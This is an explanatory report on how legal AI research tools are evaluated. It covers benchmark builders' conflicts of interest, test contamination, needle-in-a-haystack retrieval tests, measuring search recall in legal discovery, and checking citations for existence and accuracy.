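Building questions from published court decisions is cheaper but creates the opposite bias. Cases with an obvious answer are less likely to end in a written opinion, so a set drawn from opinions contains too many close cases. Neither kind of set matches the mix of questions lawyers receive.

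The choice of subjects also has a large effect on the overall score. Models on the November 2026 leaderboard averaged 48.8% fully correct answers in health law and 15.9% in family law. Vals AI says it gave more weight to the fields that professionals research most often. That weighting is reasonable for law firms, but less so for a parent in a custody dispute.

### Who is in a position to build a benchmark

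Guha and colleagues argue in "There is no free benchmark" (PNAS, July 2026) that the results of such choices depend on who makes them. As Guha writes in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), "someone has to do the benchmarking", and whoever does it has incentives and limits.

The paper identifies six choices in building an evaluation: how to define the task, which examples to pick, how to run the systems, what to measure, which systems to test and how much to publish. Any of these can skew a result. For instance, Google reported that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using a nonstandard prompting technique. When researchers tested both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 did better.

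An overall score can hide weaker performance on the cases that matter most. A model that looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays scored 0.87 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 on patients who did not yet have a chest drain, for whom a missed diagnosis was most dangerous. The choice of systems can also distort results. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, allowed a few favoured companies to test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best.

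Guha and colleagues then go through four kinds of organisation that could build public legal benchmarks:

| Builder | Advantages | Conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors of legal AI | Money and technical staff | They profit from tasks, settings and averages that flatter their products, and confidentiality may hide from them how clients use the tools |
| Law firms and other buyers | Knowledge of real use | They compete with one another, so they gain by keeping results private |
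| Academics and independent groups | Technical rigour and no product to sell | They have little money and often no access to the products, and journals expect them to publish their data |
| Bar associations, courts and government agencies | A duty to the public | They lack AI expertise and funds, and a federal agency may struggle with state law |

Organisations with money and access have reasons to bias a test, and most of the organisations that have no such reasons lack the means to run one properly. Academics can also publish a first benchmark but gain very little from re-testing the next year's products. As a result, the public has little information about how well the common products perform, which the paper describes as legal AI not being "legible".

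Guha and colleagues disclose that one of them, Christopher Manning, advises language-model companies and is a partner at an investment firm. They also disclose that Guha has consulted for CaseText and for Snorkel AI, Harvey's partner on the research questions.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but the paper's statement that no public benchmark covered legal research questions is now partly out of date. PNAS accepted the paper in October 2025, before Legal Research Bench came out. Vals AI also fits none of the four categories. It is a testing company whose business is building benchmarks, and some of its customers are companies whose products it tests.

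The paper predicts that firms will keep such knowledge to themselves. The six law firms that supplied questions for the October 2025 study are another partial exception, though sharing questions gives away less than sharing results about which tools work best. The paper also warns that large firms will steer a joint benchmark towards their own work. The published examples fit that warning, since they cover unlicensed brokers, trade associations, campaign donations, hospital paperwork and commodities rules, but not eviction, custody or criminal charges.

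### When sellers set or shape the test

Paxton AI, a start-up that sells legal research software, announced in July 2024 that its AI citator was 94% accurate on a Stanford dataset of 2,400 examples. The task is to tell whether a case was overruled. Guha and colleagues point out that the overruling in these examples is explicit. Even a program that uses only which words appear, not their order, gets nearly all of them right.

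Paxton led with the 94%, but it deserves some credit for also publishing results from its own, more realistic test. In that test, the tool had to review every later case citing a decision and judge whether the decision was still safe to rely on. It was 86% accurate overall, but when it called a case "likely good", it was wrong 18% of the time, which is a serious error rate for a lawyer deciding whether to cite the case.

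Guha and colleagues mistakenly give the citator test the headline of a different announcement from later the same month. That announcement reported that Paxton AI's tool had 93.82% accuracy on a Stanford test of hallucinations. Paxton AI had sampled 1,600 of roughly 750,000 questions, left out three types of task, and counted only the questions that the tool answered. The tool declined to answer 11.4% of the time, and it answered 83.3% of all 1,600 questions correctly.

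*Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, which Thomson Reuters, the owner of the research service Westlaw, built to evaluate its CoCounsel product. It contains hundreds of tasks with reference answers that attorneys drafted and reviewed. More than 100 legal experts contributed, and the project took over 15,000 hours of legal and engineering work, about nine times the attorney-hours behind Legal Research Bench. A former antitrust partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis wrote one of the tasks, which gives the system an antitrust complaint and asks for a memo to the client on possible defences.

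CoCoBench draws on real legal expertise, but it is not an independent test. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which uses CoCoBench to decide when a new feature is ready. A fixed core of tasks helps the company track progress, but if developers keep only the changes that raise the score on those tasks, the product will gradually overfit to them, even if nobody trains a model on the answers. The test is also somewhat circular, because Thomson Reuters' attorney-editors write and maintain the legal content that CoCounsel searches, and their expertise also shapes the tasks and grading criteria. A rival product that relied on other good sources might look worse than it is.

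*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) reports that attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks and preferred it to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The figure comes from the company that makes CoCounsel, so it needs outside confirmation. If it is even roughly right, a grader who checks responses only against the reference answer will sometimes penalise a response for being better.

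Vendors can also influence tests they don't run. Vals AI evaluates legal products only with the vendor's approval, and it lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one unnamed "big player" took part in the October 2025 study and then chose not to have its results published.

The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research study, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted on the day of publication. LexisNexis had already opted out of Vals AI's February 2025 report on other legal tasks. Thomson Reuters took part in that report, and its product had the highest average score, 79.5%, according to Vals AI's *CoCounsel* (2025).

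If vendors tend to withdraw when their results are poor, the published average will make the products on the market look better than they are. Readers can't tell how large this effect is without knowing how many vendors withdrew and what they scored. Vendors may also have reasonable grounds for withdrawing. Three months passed between the collection of answers and publication, long enough for a product to change, and a well-known vendor has more to lose from finishing one point behind a start-up.

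Vals AI says it has a customer relationship with at least one participant in the October study. There is no evidence that this changed any score. Evaluators graded anonymised answers, and no vendor saw the questions in advance. The relationship might matter more for decisions that blind grading doesn't affect, such as the terms of participation, which include a right to withdraw that vendors would be likely to ask for.

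General-purpose models are easier to test, because anyone can pay to use most of them. The Legal Research Bench leaderboard includes poor results, with scores as low as 0%. But it mostly ranks the underlying models, so it is little help to a lawyer choosing between two research products.

### Open questions and secret ones

Publishing a benchmark lets other people find its mistakes. Readers can see that the California reference answer omits treble damages only because Vals AI published the question and answer. Publication also lets researchers study why models fail and build on work that few of them could afford to repeat.

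Publishing a benchmark risks contamination, which means that test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which will probably include any benchmark that is freely available online, even if no one intends to cheat. A high score may then reflect memory. In their chapter, Guha and colleagues cite research showing that models performed quite differently on benchmarks released before and after their training data ended. They conclude that public benchmarks now come with "expiration dates".

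Agents that search the web can also find the answers online, even if they weren't trained on them. Vals AI's website shows full model answers to the trailer question, so an agent that gets the question today could find one. Vals AI avoids the problem by leaving the five public questions out of its leaderboard.

Harvey has been more open with its Legal Agent Benchmark, the set of file-based drafting tasks that Vals AI reran. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open Source Long Horizon Benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, and that Harvey released the code and a portion of the data. Harvey says researchers are already using it to explore further training of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This may well produce better legal models, but it will also make high scores on the public tasks steadily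 harder to interpret.

Keeping test material secret also has problems. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a public set of expert-graded legal work, criticises earlier legal benchmarks for keeping their expert labels closed. Outsiders can inspect only 5 of the 413 questions in Legal Research Bench, or 1.2%, and have to trust Vals AI about the rest. The private questions are not perfectly secret either, because Vals AI has to send them to a developer's servers to test a model that runs there. It can still keep the reference answers and rubrics to itself.

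Keeping the test private seems the better choice for a leaderboard that is supposed to last, because a leak can't be repaired and there are ways to check the questions without publishing them. Vals AI could, for example, let outside attorneys audit a random 50 of the 208 private questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the number of errors. If they found none, the error rate for the full set would very likely be below 6%. At four hours per question, the audit would take 200 hours, about an eighth of the time it took to build the full set.

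### Proposed remedies

Guha and colleagues don't recommend one ideal builder. They propose a different arrangement for each of three levels of funding.

With ample money, a single independent body would write the tests and run them regularly, perhaps every year. This would follow the example of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested facial recognition systems since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST runs them on private data, which makes the test hard to game. Users can see how well each system works on particular groups of people. Guha and colleagues think a large foundation with an interest in law could do the same for legal AI. They say NIST could too if it regained the resources it had before recent government cuts.

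This plan would deal with both the conflicts of interest and the contamination. However, face recognition is much easier to score than legal research. NIST knows whose face is in each picture, so a computer can mark the answers, and the correct answers stay the same over time, whereas the law changes and differs between states. Writing a set as large as Legal Research Bench for each of the 50 states would take about 82,600 attorney-hours, or a year of full-time work for about 41 lawyers, not counting grading. A realistic programme would have to cover a few states and subjects at a time.

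An organisation with about a tenth of the money could coordinate a consortium instead. Public bodies would choose the tasks and academics would design the procedures. Law firms would supply money and lawyers, and vendors would give technical support. Bar associations could let lawyers count their help towards continuing-education requirements. The precedent is MLPerf, a joint effort by universities and companies that has measured the speed of AI hardware since 2018. Guha and colleagues concede that firms would favour tasks relevant to their own practice. Firms might also want to delay publication so that competitors couldn't benefit without contributing.

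The paper also mentions a cheaper form of oversight, in which a public body certifies that an industry-run test meets set standards. This might suit CoCoBench because Thomson Reuters has already paid for the expensive part.

With even less money, Guha and colleagues would give small research grants for narrow tests, prioritizing tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction has almost no way to check the answer, while law firms can at least partly check what they buy. The paper suggests bankruptcy, housing and child custody as subjects. Family law has the lowest average score of the eight areas in Legal Research Bench, which offers some support for that priority, although the private test includes only 22 family law questions. Those questions also come from attorneys, who know which facts to include. A parent asking about custody may leave out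 the fact that decides the answer, so a grant-funded test would need questions written the way people without lawyers ask them.

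## Measuring whether a model finds the relevant authority

A model that never finds the controlling statute will probably answer a legal question wrongly, however well lawyers write the question. Developers often test how well a model finds information by planting a passage in a long text, which makes scoring easy because the tester knows where the answer is. In legal research, nobody knows in advance where the answer is, so researchers studying lawyers' searches had to estimate from samples how much the searches had missed.

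### Planted needles

Needle-in-a-haystack retrieval means finding one or a few decisive passages in a very large body of text. To test it, an evaluator inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack), gives the model the whole text and asks for the fact in the needle. The evaluator varies the haystack's length and moves the needle from the start (a depth of 0%) to the end (100%). *HISA* (2026) credits the design to Kamradt in 2023. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) uses essays by Paul Graham as the haystack.

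*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) gives the wording of one standard version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The haystack repeats lines such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The needle assigns a random seven-digit "magic number" to a random adjective-noun pair, and the prompt ends with a request for that pair's number. Only one number is right, so a program can mark the reply.

Models now find a single "needle" planted in a long text almost perfectly. *HISA* reports near-perfect retrieval by DeepSeek-V3.2 at every length and depth tested. *LeRoPE* (2026) leaves out single-needle results because even models with 2.5 billion parameters had reached the ceiling on texts no longer than their training texts. The task is easy partly because the needle looks out of place. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the needle's distinguishing feature as its "clear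 irrelevance to the rest of the passage". The question also repeats the needle's words, so the model can look for a match.

Harder versions plant several similar needles. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test where the haystack is a long artificial conversation that repeats the same request, and the model must return one particular instance, such as the third of eight. Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly during 2026. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range on OpenAI's eight-needle test, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

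A tester can also remove the wording that the question and the needle share. In a version of the trailer question, the tester might ask whether a business can stop paying rent on broken equipment, while the needle is about promises that become "irrevocable and independent". The model then has to recognise that the question and the needle are about the same thing. This is closer to legal research, where clients rarely describe their problems in the words of the statute.

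A model that scores well on simple needles may still do poorly on other tasks with long inputs. Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because developers who distrust long inputs need search software. The models it tested are also older than the ones that now do well with eight needles.

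### Court opinions as haystacks

*Beyond the Haystack* (Xia, Srikumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether needle scores carry over to legal text. It used U.S. court opinions made public after July 1, 2024, which was after the training cutoffs of the five models it tested. As a check, it also tested the models without the opinions, and accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

The model had three tasks. For 62 cases, it had to say whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision under review. For another 62, it had to say whether a named author appeared in the opinion. For 100 more, it had to say whether the opinion cited a given authority, and half of those citations were fakes made by altering the digits of real ones. The target appeared only once in the text.

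Xia and colleagues then repeated the questions with scrambled copies of the same opinions. A local scramble moved text only a short distance. A global scramble spread it over the whole document, so the words around the target no longer gave any clue to it. They treat the global scramble as equivalent to a planted-needle test.

| Model | Normal opinion | Local scramble | Global scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
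| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |

All five models did best on scrambled text that a person could hardly read. GPT-4o made more than twice as many errors on normal opinions as on globally scrambled ones. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap widened in longer documents, with errors growing 3.1 times as fast on normal text as on scrambled text. The position of the target made little difference. Xia and colleagues suggest that models follow the meaning of coherent text from sentence to sentence, and search for the exact item only when there is no meaning to follow. They accept that something else inside the models could be responsible.

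The study is good evidence that needle scores overstated how well models of 2024 could pick a reference out of a real opinion. It is weaker evidence about current models, and it used a couple of hundred questions with two possible answers each. A word processor's search command could also check whether a citation appears in a document. The bigger limitation for legal research is that the model was given the right opinion instead of having to find it.

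### When nobody planted the needle

A legal researcher first has to find the right opinions or statutes, without knowing how many there are. In the trailer question, the controlling section and any exceptions are hard to pick out because neighbouring sections of a leasing statute share most of their vocabulary. If a search for an exception finds nothing, there may be no exception, or the search may have used the wrong words.

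Finding the right statute may not help a model if it doesn't also receive the relevant articles. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received random articles from the correct statute. Its citations were accurate 37.7% of the time, compared with 47.0% when it received no text. A test that checked only whether the system had found the right statute would have scored this setup 100%.

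Search software often misses relevant legal sources in tests where the correct sources are already known. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compares 21 search methods on 525 questions, which have an average of about 1.7 relevant sections each. The best method placed 47% of the relevant sections among its top ten results. *Clerc* (2024) tests whether search models can find the cases that a court cited for a piece of legal analysis. Models without special training found only 48.3% of those cases in their first 1,000 results.

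These figures come from systems that return one ranked list, but an agent can read the results and search again with better terms. Using a court's citations as the answer key is also a little unfair, because a court rarely cites every case that would support its point. A system could return an equally good case and get no credit.

Models can also have trouble noticing that something is missing. Willison, in *AbsenceBench*, describes a test that reverses the needle task by giving the model a text and a copy with parts removed, then asking what was removed. The highest average in the results Willison reproduces was 71.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored only 30.9% on changes to computer code. Newer models may well do better. But a lawyer looking for a missing exception has a harder job than the models in this test, because the lawyer has no complete copy to compare with.

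### Recall and precision

Two standard measures describe how well a search did:

Recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents in the collection

Precision = relevant documents found / all documents found

Suppose that ten decisions are relevant to a question, and a search returns eight documents, including six of those ten. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. Anyone who reads the eight documents can work out the precision, but working out the recall requires knowing about the four decisions that the search missed.

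Researchers disagree about how much recall lawyers need. *Case law retrieval* (2022), a survey of twenty years of work, describes both the view that lawyers need every relevant decision and the view that they need one good decision quickly, because its citations lead to the rest. *High Recall, Small Data* (2024) contrasts a "completeness ideal" with the practice of lawyers under time pressure, who stop when they are "sure enough". The recall they need probably depends on the claim they want to make. One controlling statute may be enough to show that a haulier must keep paying, but a lawyer who writes that no Virginia court has ever held otherwise needs to have found every decision on the point.

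### The lawyers who thought they had found 75%

The best-known measurement of what lawyers miss is in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985). It covers just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, assembled to defend a company in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the lawsuit as a $237 million dispute over the construction of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. The lawyers were looking for evidence rather than legal authority, but recall is equally hard to measure in both kinds of search.

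Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into keyword searches on STAIRS, IBM's search system. The lawyers had said at the start that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. For each request, they read the results and asked for more searches until they believed they had more than that.

Blair and Maron calculated the results for 40 of the requests. Average precision was 79%, and average recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only the best search passed the lawyers' threshold.

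To find the missed documents, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to contain relevant material. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that these weren't the results of their own searches. The researchers did not sample the rest of the collection, so the 20% is an upper limit.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" and the relevant names. But people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with "We all know why we're here". In another search, the researchers started from the phrase "trap correction" and found that the same thing appeared in other documents as the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system",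 the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours looking for these alternative terms and stopped only because they ran out of time.

Narrowing a search by requiring more words makes the problem worse. In one of Blair and Maron's examples, the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one useful word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60% of them. If these chances are independent, a search that requires both words has a 12.6% chance of finding a given relevant document (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the search requires five words and all ten probabilities are 70%, the chance is 2.8%. The paralegals still had to narrow their searches, because many single words returned more than 10,000 documents.

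The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because about four in five of the documents they read were relevant. The searches seemed to be working, and they had no sign of what was missing. Someone who reads a model's answer with eight sound citations may likewise see no sign that other relevant authority is missing.

According to Blair, IBM had claimed recall of 80% to 90% based on internal studies. Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic text search, responded to the STAIRS study by arguing that the low recall it found was typical of working systems and even represented good performance. If Salton was right, STAIRS was not unusually poor, and lawyers' searches in general miss many relevant documents. Few people could afford to check, since the experiment took six months and cost nearly half a million dollars.

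The 20% figure is a poor guide to how today's agents will perform, because a language model can easily suggest "incident" and "difficulty" as alternatives to "accident", though it would have had more trouble with "air truck". The finding that experienced lawyers could not tell 20% recall from 75% applies more widely, since it doesn't depend on the search technology.

### Estimating recall from a sample

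e-Discovery Team's *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* (2014), a post on a blog about searching for evidence, argues that nobody can know the exact recall of a search in a large collection, and that sampling gives only a probable range. A worked example shows how wide the range can be.

A search of 1,000,000 documents returns 5,000, of which 4,000 are relevant, so precision is 80%. Reviewers then read a random sample of 2,000 from the 995,000 documents the search did not return and find 4 relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, which suggests the search missed 0.002 × 995,000, or 1,990, relevant documents. Estimated recall is 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,990), or about 67%.

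This estimate depends on four documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 540 to 5,090, so recall could be from roughly 44% to 88%. Lawyers who needed 75% recall could not tell whether they had reached it. A sample of 20,000 with 40 relevant documents would narrow the range to about 60% to 74%, but would require reading ten times as many documents.

If a sample of 2,000 documents contained no relevant ones, the reviewers still couldn't conclude that the search had found everything, only, with 95% confidence, that it had missed fewer than about 1,500 relevant documents. If the search had missed a single document that decided the case, the chance of finding it in the sample would be about 1 in 500. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how much evidence a search missed than for finding one missing statute.

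### How TREC made the estimates affordable

Starting in 2006, the Legal Track of NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) measured recall on a much larger scale. Research teams searched about 6.9 million documents released under a legal settlement with tobacco companies. They searched in response to mock document requests, modeled on those that opposing sides in a lawsuit send each other.

Simple random samples give poor estimates of the number of relevant documents when those documents are rare. In an example from the track guidelines (TREC, 2007), 700 of 7 million documents are relevant, and reviewers can read 1,000. Their sample will most likely contain no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 7,000, ten times the true number.

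TREC's traditional solution is pooling. The organisers combine the top results from each competing system, typically the first 100, and reviewers read them all. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. This works if the systems together find most of the relevant documents, which becomes less likely as collections grow. The guidelines cite findings that reviewers had probably seen 50% to 70% of the relevant documents in older collections of about 500,000 documents, but less than 20% in the 2006 legal collection.

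Small pools can also be unfair to new kinds of system. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues found that when a pool is too small for its collection, it is biased towards relevant documents that contain words from the topic's title. A later system that was better at finding relevant documents without those words would get no credit for many of them. The same could happen to a language model tested on a collection whose answer key came from keyword searches.

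The Legal Track's organisers therefore made the pools much deeper and had reviewers read only a weighted sample. In 2008, each set of results could add up to 100,000 documents per request to the pool, and reviewers typically read about 500. They read the top five documents from every set. For the others, the chance of selection was approximately

p = C / r

where r is the best rank that any system gave the document, and C is a number chosen so that the sample comes to the size the reviewers can handle. A relevant document in the sample then counts as 1/p documents. If C is 4, a document with a best rank of 400 has about a 1% chance of selection, so if reviewers read it and find it relevant, it stands for about 100 documents. A system's estimated recall is the weighted count of relevant documents it returned divided by the weighted count for the whole pool.

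This puts most of the reading where relevant documents are likely to be, while still accounting for those ranked lower. But a single low-ranked document can change an estimate considerably. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) warns of substantial errors in the estimates for individual requests and considers the averages across requests somewhat more reliable.

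They also measured a common legal practice, in which the two sides negotiate a keyword query. Members of a lawyers' working group played the two sides, with these average results over 26 requests:

| Query | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's proposal | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
| Final negotiated query | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

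The defendant has to hand over the documents, so it proposes a narrow query, which misses nearly all the relevant ones. The plaintiff's query finds ten times as many relevant documents but returns far more to read. The query the two sides negotiated had a recall of 24%, close to the previous year's 22% and Blair and Maron's 20%, but its recall varied from 0.1% to 88% between requests. The true figures may be lower, because relevant documents outside the pool don't count as missed.

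Some systems improved. In 2009, the participants included eight companies that sold such searches, and 5 of the 24 sets of results reached at least 70% recall, according to e-Discovery Team's *The Legal Implications of What Science Says About Recall* (2012).

Human review still took a long time. The reviewers in 2008, mostly law students, read about 21.5 documents an hour, so the sample of 20,000 in the worked example would take about 930 hours.

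### What search tools add, and what extra searching doesn't

Drozdov and colleagues did not measure recall in Legal Research Bench. They graded only the final answer, because different searches can lead to the same result. But they also ran the models without tools, and the models could answer little from memory, which gives some idea of how much searching contributes.

The all-pass score is the share of questions on which an answer meets every criterion and, here, also gives citations that check out. Without tools, the average all-pass score fell by 22.5 percentage points, and the average weighted score, which gives partial credit, fell by 25.6 points. Every model with tools beat every model without them. Even GPT-5.4-mini, the weakest, got 12.6% with tools, compared with 8.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 without them.

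Drozdov and colleagues note that the strongest models lost the most without tools, and conclude that these models' advantage comes from locating and reading authority rather than from memorised law. The size of the drop is weak support for this, because the strongest models had the most to lose. The proportional losses were similar, with Claude Opus 4.8 keeping about 20% of its all-pass score and GPT-5.4-mini keeping about 17%. Models without tools also had to answer in a single step, so some of the loss may come from having no chance to work in stages. A run with many steps but no search would help to separate this effect from the loss of access to sources.

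Tools help, but models that used them more did not tend to score higher. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between tool calls and all-pass scores is about −0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass score and averaged 28.7 tool calls per question. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112.3 calls and scored 15.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest calls, 21.5, and scored 20.8%.

On the trailer question, the models made between 19 and 174 tool calls, and the five with full marks all made between 37 and 45. Kimi K2.6 made 174, including 117 web searches. Its answer met every criterion but failed because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never used the case-law database and earned 76% of the rubric's points. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight sources that all checked out, but it missed one criterion.

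From these records, Drozdov and colleagues conclude that stronger agents spend their effort reading and verifying sources, while weaker ones keep searching. A long series of searches may therefore be a sign that the agent is not making progress. But the comparison is between models, and a hard question can make any of them search longer, so the finding doesn't imply that a lawyer should tell a good agent to stop early.

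The final score also can't show whether a failed answer missed the authority or misread it. Vals AI could find out with fairly little extra work, because each question already has a list of supporting sources and the harness handles every page the agent opens. Comparing the list with the pages opened would give a recall figure for each question, though it would have to allow for agents that found a different but equally good authority. Recall would not measure whether the sources an agent cites support its claims.

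### One hidden answer or a complete list

Some tests of web search avoid the problem of unknown recall by asking questions that each have only one right answer. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A legal version might describe an appeal decision through five unusual details and ask for its name. The agent might need hundreds of searches, but it could stop once it found a decision that fit all five details. A grader would only have to compare names.

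This measures persistence and skill in searching, and both matter in legal research. But many legal questions have no signal that the search is over. The clearest example is a survey of all 50 states, where the client wants a complete list.

The October 2025 study by Vals AI included one such survey, a question about hospitals' financial-assistance forms. The reference answer listed Maryland, New York and Colorado, though Colorado's programme had just ended. Counsel Stack timed out. Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source instead of searching each state's law, and none of the specialist products identified Colorado. ChatGPT correctly found the two states whose rules were still in force but cited only an article. The lawyers' answer was also substantively correct, but they lost marks for their sources and scored 55%.

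One question is far too little to rank the products, but the wider results show a similar pattern. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest. Only ChatGPT showed no difference. Vals AI expects a workflow built to search all 50 states to do much better than a single prompt.

Such a workflow would still have to be very accurate on each state. If it had a 98% chance of being right about any one state, and its errors were independent, it would get all 50 right only 36% of the time. At 99%, that rises to 61%. Most of the work is establishing that a state has no such rule, which is the hardest kind of finding to prove by searching.

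Grading is lopsided in the same way. A grader can confirm the three named states in a few minutes, but has to search the law of the other 47 to confirm that there is no fourth. Whoever wrote the reference answer faced the same task and may have missed a state, in which case a model that correctly named it would lose marks. Graders can reduce this risk by checking any extra state a model names before marking it wrong, and adding it to the reference answer if it is correct. They would still miss any state that neither the reference answer nor any model named.

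## Checking the citations in an answer

A citation can fail in four ways: the source may not exist, it may not say what the answer claims, it may no longer be good law, or it may not govern the client's case. Software can confirm whether a source exists in most cases, but deciding whether it governs the client's case usually takes a lawyer. Checking citations also won't reveal authorities that the answer left out.

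### Does the source exist?

In 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Anyone who looked up the decisions would have found no record of them.

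A U.S. case citation shows where the case is printed. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series, which prints the decisions of federal appeals courts. CourtListener, a free database from the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a Citation Lookup page that takes the user to the cited case, one citation at a time. Developers can check a whole brief with a related service, which compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it can't find.

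A citation can give the volume and page of a real case but the wrong case name. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program therefore has to compare the names too, while allowing for the many ways lawyers abbreviate them.

A citation that the software can't find may still be real. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four models and checked the statute articles they cited against a database compiled from court decisions. By this check, the models had invented 15% to 21% of their citations. Ovcharov then checked the same answers against a far larger version of the database, built ten weeks later, and the rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the four models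 also changed. All 54 citations flagged using the smaller database were to real articles.

Four citations were not found in the larger database. Two were to article numbers higher than any in the code cited, and one was to a real article that no decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the last one, which may be a repealed provision. A failed lookup is a good reason to investigate a citation, but the number of failed lookups shows how many citations were invented only if the database is nearly complete.

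Legal Research Bench checks the sources in each answer and counts the whole answer as wrong if any web address is invalid or leads to something other than the authority named. Drozdov and colleagues report that 4.3% of all runs, or about 230, met every criterion in the rubric but failed this check. Another 27.2% passed both. So about one in seven answers that met every criterion failed because of their sources.

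A model doesn't have to cite very carelessly to fail that often. If each link has a 2% chance of being bad, and the errors are independent, an answer with eight links will fail about 15% of the time. Some bad links may also come from miscopying the address of the right statute, which a lawyer could fix in a minute. If an answer links to the right section but misreads it, only the rubric can catch the error.

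### Does the source say what the answer claims?

Software can search a source for quoted words, though an error in a published statute can cause a false alarm, as in the trailer question. But most legal answers paraphrase, so someone has to read the source. Finding a similar sentence isn't enough, because a court opinion also describes the parties' arguments, the lower court's ruling and laws the court is about to strike down.

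One answer from the research tool Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that Missouri had made unauthorised camping on state land a crime. In that opinion, the Missouri Supreme Court described the law and held it unconstitutional, but the answer didn't mention the holding. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic hallucination" for cases like this, in which a model has the authoritative text and still misrepresents it.

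A second model can do some of the reading. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs that lawyers filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted citation errors into half of them. They added 300 model-written summaries of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. They then asked five models to find the errors. The best, GPT-5 with search tools, had a recall of 84.4%. It found 83.2% of the misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

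GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right. A few of the other warnings may have flagged real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the agent also found errors in older briefs that nobody had altered. But most briefs contain fewer errors than this test did, so in practice an even larger share of the warnings would probably be false. A lawyer can use a checker like this to decide which citations to examine first, but not to confirm that the rest are sound.

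### Is it still good law?

Lawyers have relied for decades on software called a citator for this check. The main citators come with paid subscriptions, and Free Law Project is building a free one that uses AI. It first asked whether a model can tell when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another, and assembled a test set of about 1,000 records, including 149 overruled opinions (Free Law Project, 2025). According to Hicks, more than 80 volunteer legal experts have since helped build a benchmark of good and bad law.

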